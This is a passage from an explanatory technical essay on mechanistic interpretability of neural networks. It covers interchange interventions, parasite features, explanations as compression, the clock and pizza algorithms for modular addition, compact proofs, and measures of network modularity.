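| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can read u as "at least one input is 1" and v as "both inputs are 1". The network then outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. But we can also read u as the answer itself, with 1 meaning "different" and 0 or 2 meaning "the same". The output then copies that answer. Both readings are consistent on all four inputs.

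An interchange intervention can distinguish the first reading from the copying algorithm. Let the base be (1, 1) and the source (1, 0), and replace u with its source value of 1. The network computes 1 − 2 = −1 and answers 0, as the first reading predicts, whereas the copying algorithm predicts 1. However, the copying algorithm passes if we match its variable to u and v together, because swapping both units always transfers the source's answer. Both algorithms then have an IIA of 100 percent in the same network.

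Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and use the same strategy, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that definition our two algorithms are incompatible, although one only describes the same computation in less detail. If a network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, the value may also pass the test in both places, and both locations are correct. So some of the multiplicity of explanations is probably harmless.

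Méloux and colleagues note that people tend to prefer a single coherent explanation, while many philosophers of science accept several explanations of the same thing if they serve different purposes. A pragmatic option is to accept any explanation that lets us predict or control the network. Other options are to adopt stricter criteria or to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

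Whether a perfect score on the intervention test is enough seems to depend on the claim. If we only want to know what a certain swap will do, it doesn't matter that two algorithms predict the same result. If we claim that the network runs one algorithm rather than another, we also need an experiment for which the two predict different results.

### Swaps through an inactive direction

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that can occur when researchers swap only part of a layer's activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains the illusion using two directions in activation space. One separates two kinds of input but doesn't affect the output, while the other can change the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs.

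Suppose that unit a holds −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, and that no later unit uses it. Unit d is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but the output would change if d rose to 1. No later unit uses a, so swapping a alone doesn't change the output. Swapping d alone doesn't change it either, because d is 0 in both the base and the source.

Now we rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees and swap along the diagonal, the direction in which a and d increase together. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), they differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives (0, 1). The swap raises d to 1 and changes the output, so the diagonal looks like a variable the network uses, even though it has no effect on ordinary inputs.

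Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, who had also co-written the original paper, replied that year. They argued that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it changes activations that later layers ignore. A network may spread a genuine feature over several units even if later layers use only some of them.

A small change to the example shows why this point is reasonable. Suppose that a and d both hold −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, and that later layers still use only d. The diagonal is now a fair description of how the network stores the feature, even though its a component has no effect on the output. Since the direction is the same as in the illusion, we can't distinguish the two cases by direction alone. We also need to know how d behaves on ordinary inputs. Swapping d alone changes the output here but not in the original example.

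### Joining two unrelated directions

The steering direction doesn't have to be inactive. Sutter and colleagues (2026) show that a map can join two directions that a model uses normally but for unrelated purposes. They call the result a parasite feature.

Their example is an invented grammar rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". A competent model of English doesn't follow this rule, so a sound test should reject it.

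Imagine a model that handles singular and plural verbs correctly. We add a unit that holds −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but give it no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. Another value in the same layer, s, controls the verb, which is singular if s is below −0.5 and plural if s is above 0.5. For every singular subject, s is −1.

With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the two values go from (−1, −1) to (1, −1). A 45-degree rotation and a swap along the diagonal would add 1 to each of the base's values. That raises s to 0, which is not enough for a plural verb. A rotation measures the difference between two inputs along the same direction in which it then moves the activations. Other linear maps can measure along one direction and move along another:

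new activations = base + [r · (source − base)] w.

Here r is the direction the map reads, w is the direction in which it moves the activations, and r · w must equal 1. Let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1.5). The map reads a gender difference of 2 and adds (2, 3) to the base. The result is (1, 2), so s is well above 0.5 and the verb becomes plural. The gender unit appears to control the verb, although the model never uses that unit.

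Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever

gap / spread > (maximum + threshold) / (2 × separation).

The threshold is the size of s at which the verb is definitely plural or singular, here 0.5. The maximum is the largest size of s on ordinary inputs, here 1, and the gap is the smallest distance between the size of s on those inputs and the threshold, here 0.5. If the gender unit is slightly noisy but stays within 0.1 of −1 or 1, the separation, its smallest distance from 0, is 0.9, and the spread within each gender is 0.2. The left side is then 2.5 and the right side is about 0.83, so the condition holds easily. The map must multiply gender differences enough to move a man's activations into the plural region when the source is a woman, but not so much that small differences between two men change the verb.

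A similar theorem covers rotations, but only if the separation is larger than the maximum and the threshold combined, and variation within each gender is limited. In our example, the separation would have to exceed 1.5. A rotation would work if the gender unit held −3 and 3, because swapping along the diagonal would then raise s from −1 to 2.

The map in this example would still fail a complete interchange test. When both the base and the source are women, the invented rule predicts a plural verb, but the verb stays singular after the swap. The problem is more serious when the model already gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, because it then doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy.

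### Grammar and addition in real models

To test the invented rule in real models, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. They compared plain rotations with slightly more flexible maps, which rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to only two of the new coordinates. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap increases the odds of the intended verb form, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model now prefers that form.

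The flexible maps had strong effects in Pythia-1B. In two other models, the best scores in any layer were:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation with a two-coordinate linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.83 means the odds rose about 17-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation raised the odds 13-fold, slightly better than the more flexible map. For comparison, a flexible map for real subject-verb agreement scored 4.3 in Pythia-1B, about a 74-fold increase.

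Nobody would seriously propose the invented rule as an account of English. Addition is a more worrying case, because a network could plausibly have a feature for carrying the one. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry a 1 to the tens. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If we replace the carry of 1 in the first problem with the 0 from the second, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

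Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1 percent of such problems right. An earlier benchmark had proposed the carry as one of the model's internal variables, but rotations couldn't find it. Sutter and colleagues found a flexible map in layer 20 that produced the expected changes, which might suggest that the rotations were too simple.

They then trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. These are negative controls, because a carry from the units column always adds 10. Every version was at least 96.6 percent accurate. Success with a change of 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

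The researchers also removed the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell only to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a reported variation of 0.13. The model apparently relies little on the dimensions that seemed to represent the carry. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing components. Llama could also have a carry variable in a non-linear form.

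### Recognising a parasite

A parasite feature, by definition, joins causally independent directions, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they use "causally independent" informally. They suggest two conditions, either of which should usually be enough to establish independence. The first is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along the direction that separates the inputs does not shift the point at which the other direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, since a model might process related properties separately or compensate for an interaction between two directions.

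The first condition is most useful when the proposed algorithm is already absurd. It doesn't help with addition, where a carry should change the answer by ten, so there we have to look at how the model uses the directions.

One useful check is to move activations to many points in the plane that the map has found and record the output at each. For the invented grammar rule and for addition, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, and the ordinary inputs all lay in a region where the output did not change. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. These results come from a few examples, and right angles alone don't prove that two directions are unrelated.

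Checking whether a swap produces unusual activations may not be enough either. In Makelov and colleagues' illusion, the swap activates a direction that is normally inactive, but a parasite feature can use a direction that is active on other ordinary inputs, so the new activations may look normal. Wu and colleagues' defence of ignored directions doesn't settle this case, because the model may use both directions for different purposes.

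### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to limit which alignment maps are allowed. The strictest limit matches each variable to separate units, but this can reject the right algorithm, as it did for the two-unit network. Allowing only rotations avoids that problem and still excludes maps like our table of twelve chosen answers. It also prevents circuit M* from being turned into circuit M, since the previous section showed that no linear map can do this.

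The usual justification for allowing only linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features in linear subspaces of activation space, such as directions or planes. If this is true, a linear map should be able to find a feature without doing the network's computation for it. The Pythia results offer some support, because linear maps improved as the model learned the task, while the strongest non-linear maps succeeded from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. A test that assumes linear encoding also can't establish that the encoding is linear.

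Other evidence suggests that some encodings aren't linear, at least in the simplest sense. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle in language models' activations, and numbers arranged along a helix. Recurrent networks can also store sequences in non-linear form. Some of these findings may still fit a linear account, because Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that a linear feature can have several dimensions. If the days form a circle in a plane, a rotation can isolate the plane, and we can swap both of its coordinates together. A rotation would still fail if two variables overlapped so that no choice of linear subspaces could separate them.

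The results on parasite features weaken the case for linear maps in general. The maps that found the supposed carry were only slightly more flexible than rotations, yet they could make the carry signal change a sum by almost any amount. Rotations are safer because they can't amplify a small difference, but the theorem shows that they can also find parasite features, though under stricter conditions. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations scored about as well on the invented grammar rule as the more flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues mention parasite features as a possible reason for this but leave the question open.

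A low score is also hard to interpret. If no rotation isolates a carry variable in Llama, the model may not have one, or it may encode the carry in a form that rotations can't separate. Allowing only rotations is a sensible starting point, but neither passing nor failing the test is enough to establish whether a network runs an algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. In other cases, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same problem arose earlier with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property for itself. Researchers never agreed on a solution, though they tried comparing a probe's score with its ability to memorise arbitrary labels, measuring how accuracy changed with the probe's complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the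 labels with the probe's help.

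## Short descriptions as a criterion of structure

One proposal is that a system has structure to the extent that we can predict what it does from a description much shorter, in bits, than its input-output table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly define structure as compressibility. They give the example of an ideal pendulum. An equation and the starting conditions are enough to work out its position at any time, without a stored list of positions.

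### Bars and wrong dots

The best-known philosophical version of the idea comes from Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*. He wanted to know whether beliefs are real, and began with the simpler case of six printed pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. It printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, to form five black bars, and it added random error, more in some pictures than in others. The bars are visible in most of the pictures, but one has so much error that it looks completely random.

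We can send someone an exact copy of a picture by listing all the dots, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

A two-part code makes this count precise:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model).

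The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and the second is the number needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the rule for the bars takes 50 bits. Ten more bits are enough to specify k, the number of wrong dots. There are C(900, k) ways to choose k dots out of 900, so specifying which ones are wrong takes log2 C(900, k) bits.

| Wrong dots | Rule | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
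| 9 | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| 225 | 50 | 735 | 785 |
| 450 | 50 | 905 | 955 |

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in one of Dennett's pictures, mentioning the bars still shortens the description by 115 bits. If half of the dots are wrong, mentioning the bars makes the description longer, so by Dennett's criterion they are no longer a pattern in the picture, even though the program used them to make the picture.

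The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The length also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages U and V,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

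where c is the length of a program that lets a U computer run programs written in V. This constant is the same for every string x, so it hardly matters for very long strings. It can matter a great deal for a single short one. If we add an instruction to the language that prints our string, the string's complexity falls to almost nothing.

Dennett considers a version of this trick, in which we name the pictures A to F and send only a letter. He replies that a system of description has to cover every possible picture, and that names for all the 900-dot pictures would take 900 bits. But even a language that covers every picture can reserve a one-bit code for a favourite and make all the other codes one bit longer, so we have to choose the language before we see the data. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a colleague base their criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity,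 the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another. This criterion at least makes explicit the information the computer starts with.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is a convenient test case because we know the rule exactly. Numbers wrap around when they reach a limit, called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each. There are several ways to shorten it:

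| Description | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Full table | 87,000 |
| Half the table, using a + b = b + a | 44,000 |
| Ordinary addition, then a table of the 225 possible sums | 1,500 |
| The Python expression (a+b)%113 | 72 |

The description would still be short if the system made a few mistakes. If it gave 128 wrong answers, about one percent of the total, listing the corrections would take about 1,900 bits. The formula and the corrections together would be only about two percent as long as the table.

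These figures describe the function, and a network that computes it may be much less compact. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks that turn each input number into a list of 128 values. With a modulus of 113 and 16 bits per value, these lists alone take about 231,000 bits, more than twice the size of the table. The argument from size therefore can't rule out a lookup table in such a network.

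Large language models, by contrast, pass the proposed test whatever happens inside them, because their weights are a much shorter description than their tables. A trillion parameters take about 10^13 bits, while the table for the model in the earlier example has 10^4699 rows. To learn more, we need a description that is shorter than the weights and also predicts the network's internal values.

### The clock and the pizza

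In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined small transformers that had learned modular addition. According to McCracken and colleagues, Nanda's team found waves at three to eight frequencies in each network's weights and activations. For addition modulo 113, the network uses each frequency k to place the number a on a circle at an angle of 360ka/113 degrees, then adds the angles of the two inputs.

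With k = 1, for example, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 117.9, the angle for 37. The network holds the sines and cosines of the angles, so it adds them by multiplying, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(360k(a + b − c)/113). With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. Adding a second frequency, k = 30, brings the right answer's total to 2 and the neighbour's to 0.90. A number four places away still totals 1.90, so more frequencies are useful.

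Nanda and colleagues supported this account with ablations. Nobody could have derived it from the formula (a+b)%113, which mentions no angles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found the same circles. It contrasts these two-dimensional circles with a general theory of trained networks that predicts an arrangement in 112 dimensions for this modulus.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks do something else. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the inputs on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, in the direction of half the total angle or directly opposite. A later layer doubles the angle, which makes these two directions the same. The score for c is then

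|cos(180k(a − b)/113)| × cos(360k(a + b − c)/113).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, although that distance doesn't affect the right answer. For example, 28 + 28 and 0 + 56 both equal 56. With k = 1, the first factor is 1 for 28 + 28 but only 0.014 for 0 + 56, because 0 and 56 are nearly opposite on the circle and their average is close to the centre. Another frequency can compensate. With k = 2, the first factor for 0 + 56 is almost 1.

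Two networks could therefore agree on all 12,769 answers while one uses the clock algorithm and the other uses the pizza algorithm. Training settings influence which algorithm a network learns, and Zhong and colleagues found both in a single network.

Their explanation left out how the layer doubles the angle. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they ran every possible input through the layer to show that it does, so that part of their short explanation was a table of inputs and outputs. The later paper tries to replace the table with an account of how the layer works, in which the layer approximates an integral by a sum.

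### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

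Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but networks can still do something similar. A wave with k = 2 goes round the circle twice, so it places 0 and 57 only 3.2 degrees apart. With a modulus of 114, the two numbers would be at the same point and belong to the same coset. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that a wave places close together an approximate coset. In their account, each unit responds to one such set, and the network combines sets from several frequencies until one answer stands out.

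They prove that a modest number of frequencies is enough. With a modulus of 113, six frequencies chosen at random from the 56 available have at least a 90 percent chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by more than 0.6, on a scale where the right answer scores 6. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding of three to eight frequencies.

The team also trained transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers and many settings. Replacing the units' values with simple waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although later layers of the transformers needed a second type of wave. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that the two kinds of network are closely related. The discs in pizza networks are flattened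 versions of a ring-shaped surface that appears in other networks.

This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but it doesn't make the clock and the pizza identical. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. To cover many networks at once, they leave out how each one combines the inputs. We therefore need the longer description to predict whether a particular network's scores will depend on a − b.

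### The length of a proof

Two explanations can also conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two studies of networks that combine rearrangements of a list. Both explanations seemed valid, but their mechanisms were mutually inconsistent. Researchers therefore need some way to score explanations.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. They score the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the real one. Running the network on every input always proves its exact accuracy, but takes a long time. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that guarantees nearly the same accuracy.

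The thirteen-unit network shows the trade-off. It also works if its four inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 100 million combinations. As before, let a be the difference between the first two inputs and b the difference between the last two. The output is ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

| What the proof uses | Cases to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's workings | 100,000,000 | 100% |
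| Only a and b affect the output | 10,000 | 100% |
| The formula for the output | 3 | 100% |
| The formula, but only for inputs where neither pair matches | 1 | 98.01% |

If both pairs match, the output is 0. If only one matches, the output is 0.01 times the other pair's difference, which is above 0. If neither matches, a and b are both between 1 and 99, so |a − b| is smaller than 0.99(a + b) and the output is 0. This last case makes up 98.01 percent of the inputs, so a proof that covers only this case is shorter but gives a weaker guarantee.

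Gross and colleagues tested the method on one-layer transformers without the usual ReLU layer, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Proofs that used more understanding of the network took less computation, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Gross and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. They couldn't shorten one part of the proof much, and they gained no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

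The main obstacle was "structureless errors". A trained network's weights never fit a neat explanation exactly, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which the small discrepancies all add up instead of partly cancelling. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. A correct explanation can therefore get a poor guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, but note that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

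### Counting the bits in activations

Another approach is to measure how briefly we can describe a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary it learns. Researchers usually prefer dictionaries that need few active features at a time.

A preference for few active features would favor a dictionary with a separate feature for every input, which would need only one active feature each time but would be a lookup table. A milder form of the problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one useful feature with several narrower ones.

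*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures the length of a description in bits instead of counting active features. The two measures can disagree. Suppose one dictionary has about a thousand features and uses ten at a time. Naming each active feature takes 10 bits, and giving its strength might take 8 more, so the description takes 10 × 18 = 180 bits. A second dictionary has about a million features and uses eight at a time. Each name now takes 20 bits, so the description takes 8 × 28 = 224 bits. The second dictionary uses fewer features at a time but gives longer descriptions, and the dictionary itself is also much longer.

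Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits avoided unwanted feature splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the explanation unique. Ayonrinde worked on both papers, so this is not an independent assessment. The uniqueness claim also needs care, because *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders in general do not give a unique set of features. A scoring rule can select one set without showing that it reflects the network's own structure better than the others.

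A more basic problem is that the features may describe the activations well but have little effect on what the network does next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shortens the description of the weights a network uses on each input, but acknowledges that this too is only a substitute for describing the computation. It adds that researchers still lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a formal basis for one, using measures of faithfulness and complexity that are easier to compute than the full description length.

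### What else an explanation needs

A short description isn't necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not the chat program or other software around it.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
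- It is causal-mechanistic, so it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, because it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The expression (a+b)%113 fails the third condition because none of its steps match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the clock account as an example of an explanation that does match a model's internal steps. But a complete record of every multiplication seems to meet all four conditions too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a record is always available and call it the "straightforward explanation", though usually not a good one, because it is long and unilluminating.

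Simplicity is one of the virtues they use to choose between valid explanations. They rank it among the three most important, together with success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. With logarithms to base 2, −log Acc(E) is the number of bits needed to state the data once we have the explanation. Making this quantity as large as possible is therefore the same as making the two-part code as short as possible. An extra clause that rescues a failed prediction has to save more bits than it adds.

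Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, the number of bits it takes to state, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, as they did with the two dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right choice of measure as an open question.

### Choosing a language for a network

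The choice of language matters even for modular addition. The Python expression takes 72 bits only if we already have Python, and the software that runs Python takes up millions of bits, far more than the table. In a simpler language, adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more takes only a few basic instructions, so the rule is still much shorter than the table.

The clock and the pizza are much closer in length, and which is shorter could depend on the language. If multiplication is a basic instruction, the clock has the advantage. If the language has only weighted sums and ReLU, the pizza does, because it uses absolute values, and the absolute value of x is exactly ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whereas a finite ReLU network can only approximate multiplication.

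The best response is to describe algorithms in terms of the network's own operations, which makes the choice of language less arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues reasoned similarly when they suggested that networks with no natural tendency to multiply would be more likely to learn the pizza algorithm. But we can only learn from such descriptions which algorithm would be simpler for the network to implement, and we have to examine the trained network to find out which one it uses.

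### Which errors to ignore

An explanation can always be shorter if we allow it to be wrong more often. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both make money, and Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

He also thinks this can be worthwhile. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule. A pattern of about 10^13 cells could in principle play chess. We could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, or quickly guess its next move by asking what a good chess player would do. The second method will sometimes be wrong, but the first is hopelessly slow. The second method mainly saves time, which a count of bits leaves out and the length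 of a proof partly captures.

A two-part code limits how much we can gain by ignoring errors, because every correction adds bits. But the number of bits doesn't depend on how much the error matters to us. If a network gives dangerous answers to a hundred inputs out of a billion, a description that omits them may be very short and accurate but useless to someone checking for danger. The length of a description also depends on what we count as data. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* notes that random noise is easy to compress if we only need to reproduce its statistics, as when we model coin tosses by tossing a coin.

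Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on the purpose. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also decide how to measure precision. Once we have fixed the purpose and the measure, one explanation can still be both shorter and more accurate than another, and therefore better.

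Dennett goes further and argues that two interpretations of a person could both predict well over a lifetime yet disagree about a crucial decision, with no deeper fact to settle which describes the person's real beliefs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic about networks, because we can check an explanation against the activations in every layer. If it predicts them all, including after interventions, they think it would be a miracle for it to be badly wrong. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. Predictive success is better evidence that an explanation is approximately true than that it is the only one, since Méloux and colleagues found several explanations that passed the usual tests on one small network.

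### Networks without a short description

A network might also have no short explanation. Suppose we fill the 12,769 entries of the table with random numbers and train a network until it has memorised them. Its answers almost certainly have no description much shorter than 87,000 bits. The criterion gives the right result here, because the network has found no rule that connects one answer with another.

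Large networks probably combine some general algorithms with many narrow rules and some memorised facts. A description could be far shorter than the weights and still be too long for anyone to read. Compressing a trillion parameters a thousandfold would leave a billion numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that models may sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules. They conjecture that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of such systems, given good enough explanations, but offer no argument for this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise describes the existence of an understandable mechanism as a guiding belief of the field, which does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

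Dennett's pictures suggest that a network can contain a real pattern without being regular throughout, since the bars were real even with a quarter of the dots wrong. Researchers can describe the regular part and list the rest as exceptions, as long as the total is shorter than a full listing. If they find no such description, one may still exist, because no general method finds the shortest description.

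## When a network really has separate parts

A system is easier to describe if we can study its parts one at a time. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature starts out uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach about the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. We can therefore study each room alone over a few hours, and we need to know only each room's average temperature to study the building over several days.

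A neural network could have separate parts in two senses. Modularity of connections means its units fall into groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. Modularity of function means different components do different jobs, so the network can still do the other jobs if the components for one are removed. A network can have either kind of modularity without the other.

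### Counting the links between groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured modularity of connections. They treated each unit as a point and each weight as a link, whose strength is the size of the weight without its sign. For any division of the units into groups, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight leaving the group) / (total weight attached to the group).

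A group's total adds up the links of every unit in it, so links inside the group count twice. If no links cross between groups, the n-cut is 0. If the links are unrelated to the groups, and there are k groups of equal size, then about 1 − 1/k of each group's total goes to other groups, and the n-cut is about k − 1. Filan and colleagues used an approximate method to find a good division into twelve groups. Before training, their fully connected networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, not far below the 11 expected when the groups are unrelated to the links.

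A trained network might score lower simply because a few of its weights are large. As negative controls, the team therefore also measured networks with the trained weights shuffled within each layer, which keeps their values but changes their arrangement.

An earlier report on the project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compared each network with 320 shuffles. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. So did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The report called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

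In the 2021 study, six large photo-recognition networks trained by other researchers were all reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 of their shuffles. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more clusterable than its shuffles, unless training included both pruning, which removes most of the weights, and dropout, which switches off random units.

The team also designed tasks that should encourage separate parts. Each picture showed two digits side by side. In one version the two digits always matched, and the network had to name the digit. In the other they differed, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum, so it would be useful to process each half separately first. Networks trained on the adding task were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, as the researchers expected, but their n-cuts were no lower.

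A low n-cut can also be misleading. Some networks scored almost 0 because a small group of units had nearly lost its links to the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can change the score without changing the network's outputs. Suppose a unit receives a weight of 1 from its own group and sends a weight of 1 to another group, so half of the weight attached to it leaves the group. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 reduces that share to about 1 percent.

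### Two paths hidden by a rotation

A rotation can completely hide a network's separate parts. For example, a network could have two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no ReLU. Each layer copies its input, so h1 = x1, h2 = x2, y1 = h1 and y2 = h2. The network consists of two unconnected paths, so its n-cut for two groups is 0.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the next layer:

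- h1 = 0.707x1 − 0.707x2
- h2 = 0.707x1 + 0.707x2
- y1 = 0.707h1 + 0.707h2
- y2 = −0.707h1 + 0.707h2

The input (3, 1) gives hidden values of 1.41 and 2.83, and the output is (3, 1) again. The function is unchanged, but each hidden unit is now linked to both inputs and both outputs. The best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1, the value we would expect if the links ignored the groups.

This works because the hidden units only add their weighted inputs. With ReLU, the input (1, 3) would set h1 to 0 instead of −1.41, and the output would be (2, 2). As with the tent map, reordering and rescaling are the only changes to ReLU units that always preserve the output. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and only reordering always preserves the output of those units' network.

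A transformer has other places where rotations are harmless. The small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for example, is a transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and six attention heads per layer.

- We can rotate the whole residual stream, because every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix that can undo the rotation. The model also divides the stream by its overall size before each component reads it. A rotation doesn't change that size, so we only have to move the scaling factors that follow into the next matrices.
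- An attention head decides where to look by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, entry by entry and adding up the results. Rotating both lists together normally has no effect on the sum. But this model marks each token's position by turning pairs of entries through an angle, so we can safely rotate only within those pairs.
- We can also change the coordinates of the information a head passes on, as long as the head's output matrix undoes the change. We can't generally mix this information between heads, because they look at different tokens.

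It therefore makes sense to ask which hidden units with a ReLU or GELU belong together, but to give less weight to single coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would change an n-cut that included those coordinates without changing what the model does.

### Removing the weights for one job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected to clustering units for a related reason. Two functions can share a unit without sharing any of the weights that compute them, so a unit may do little more than pass signals along. They looked for modules among the weights instead.

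Their method freezes the weights of a trained network and learns a mask that marks each weight to keep or remove. It trains the mask on one part of the task and penalises every weight kept. The remaining weights should be enough for that part. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the others, which shows whether the network can still do the rest of the task without them.

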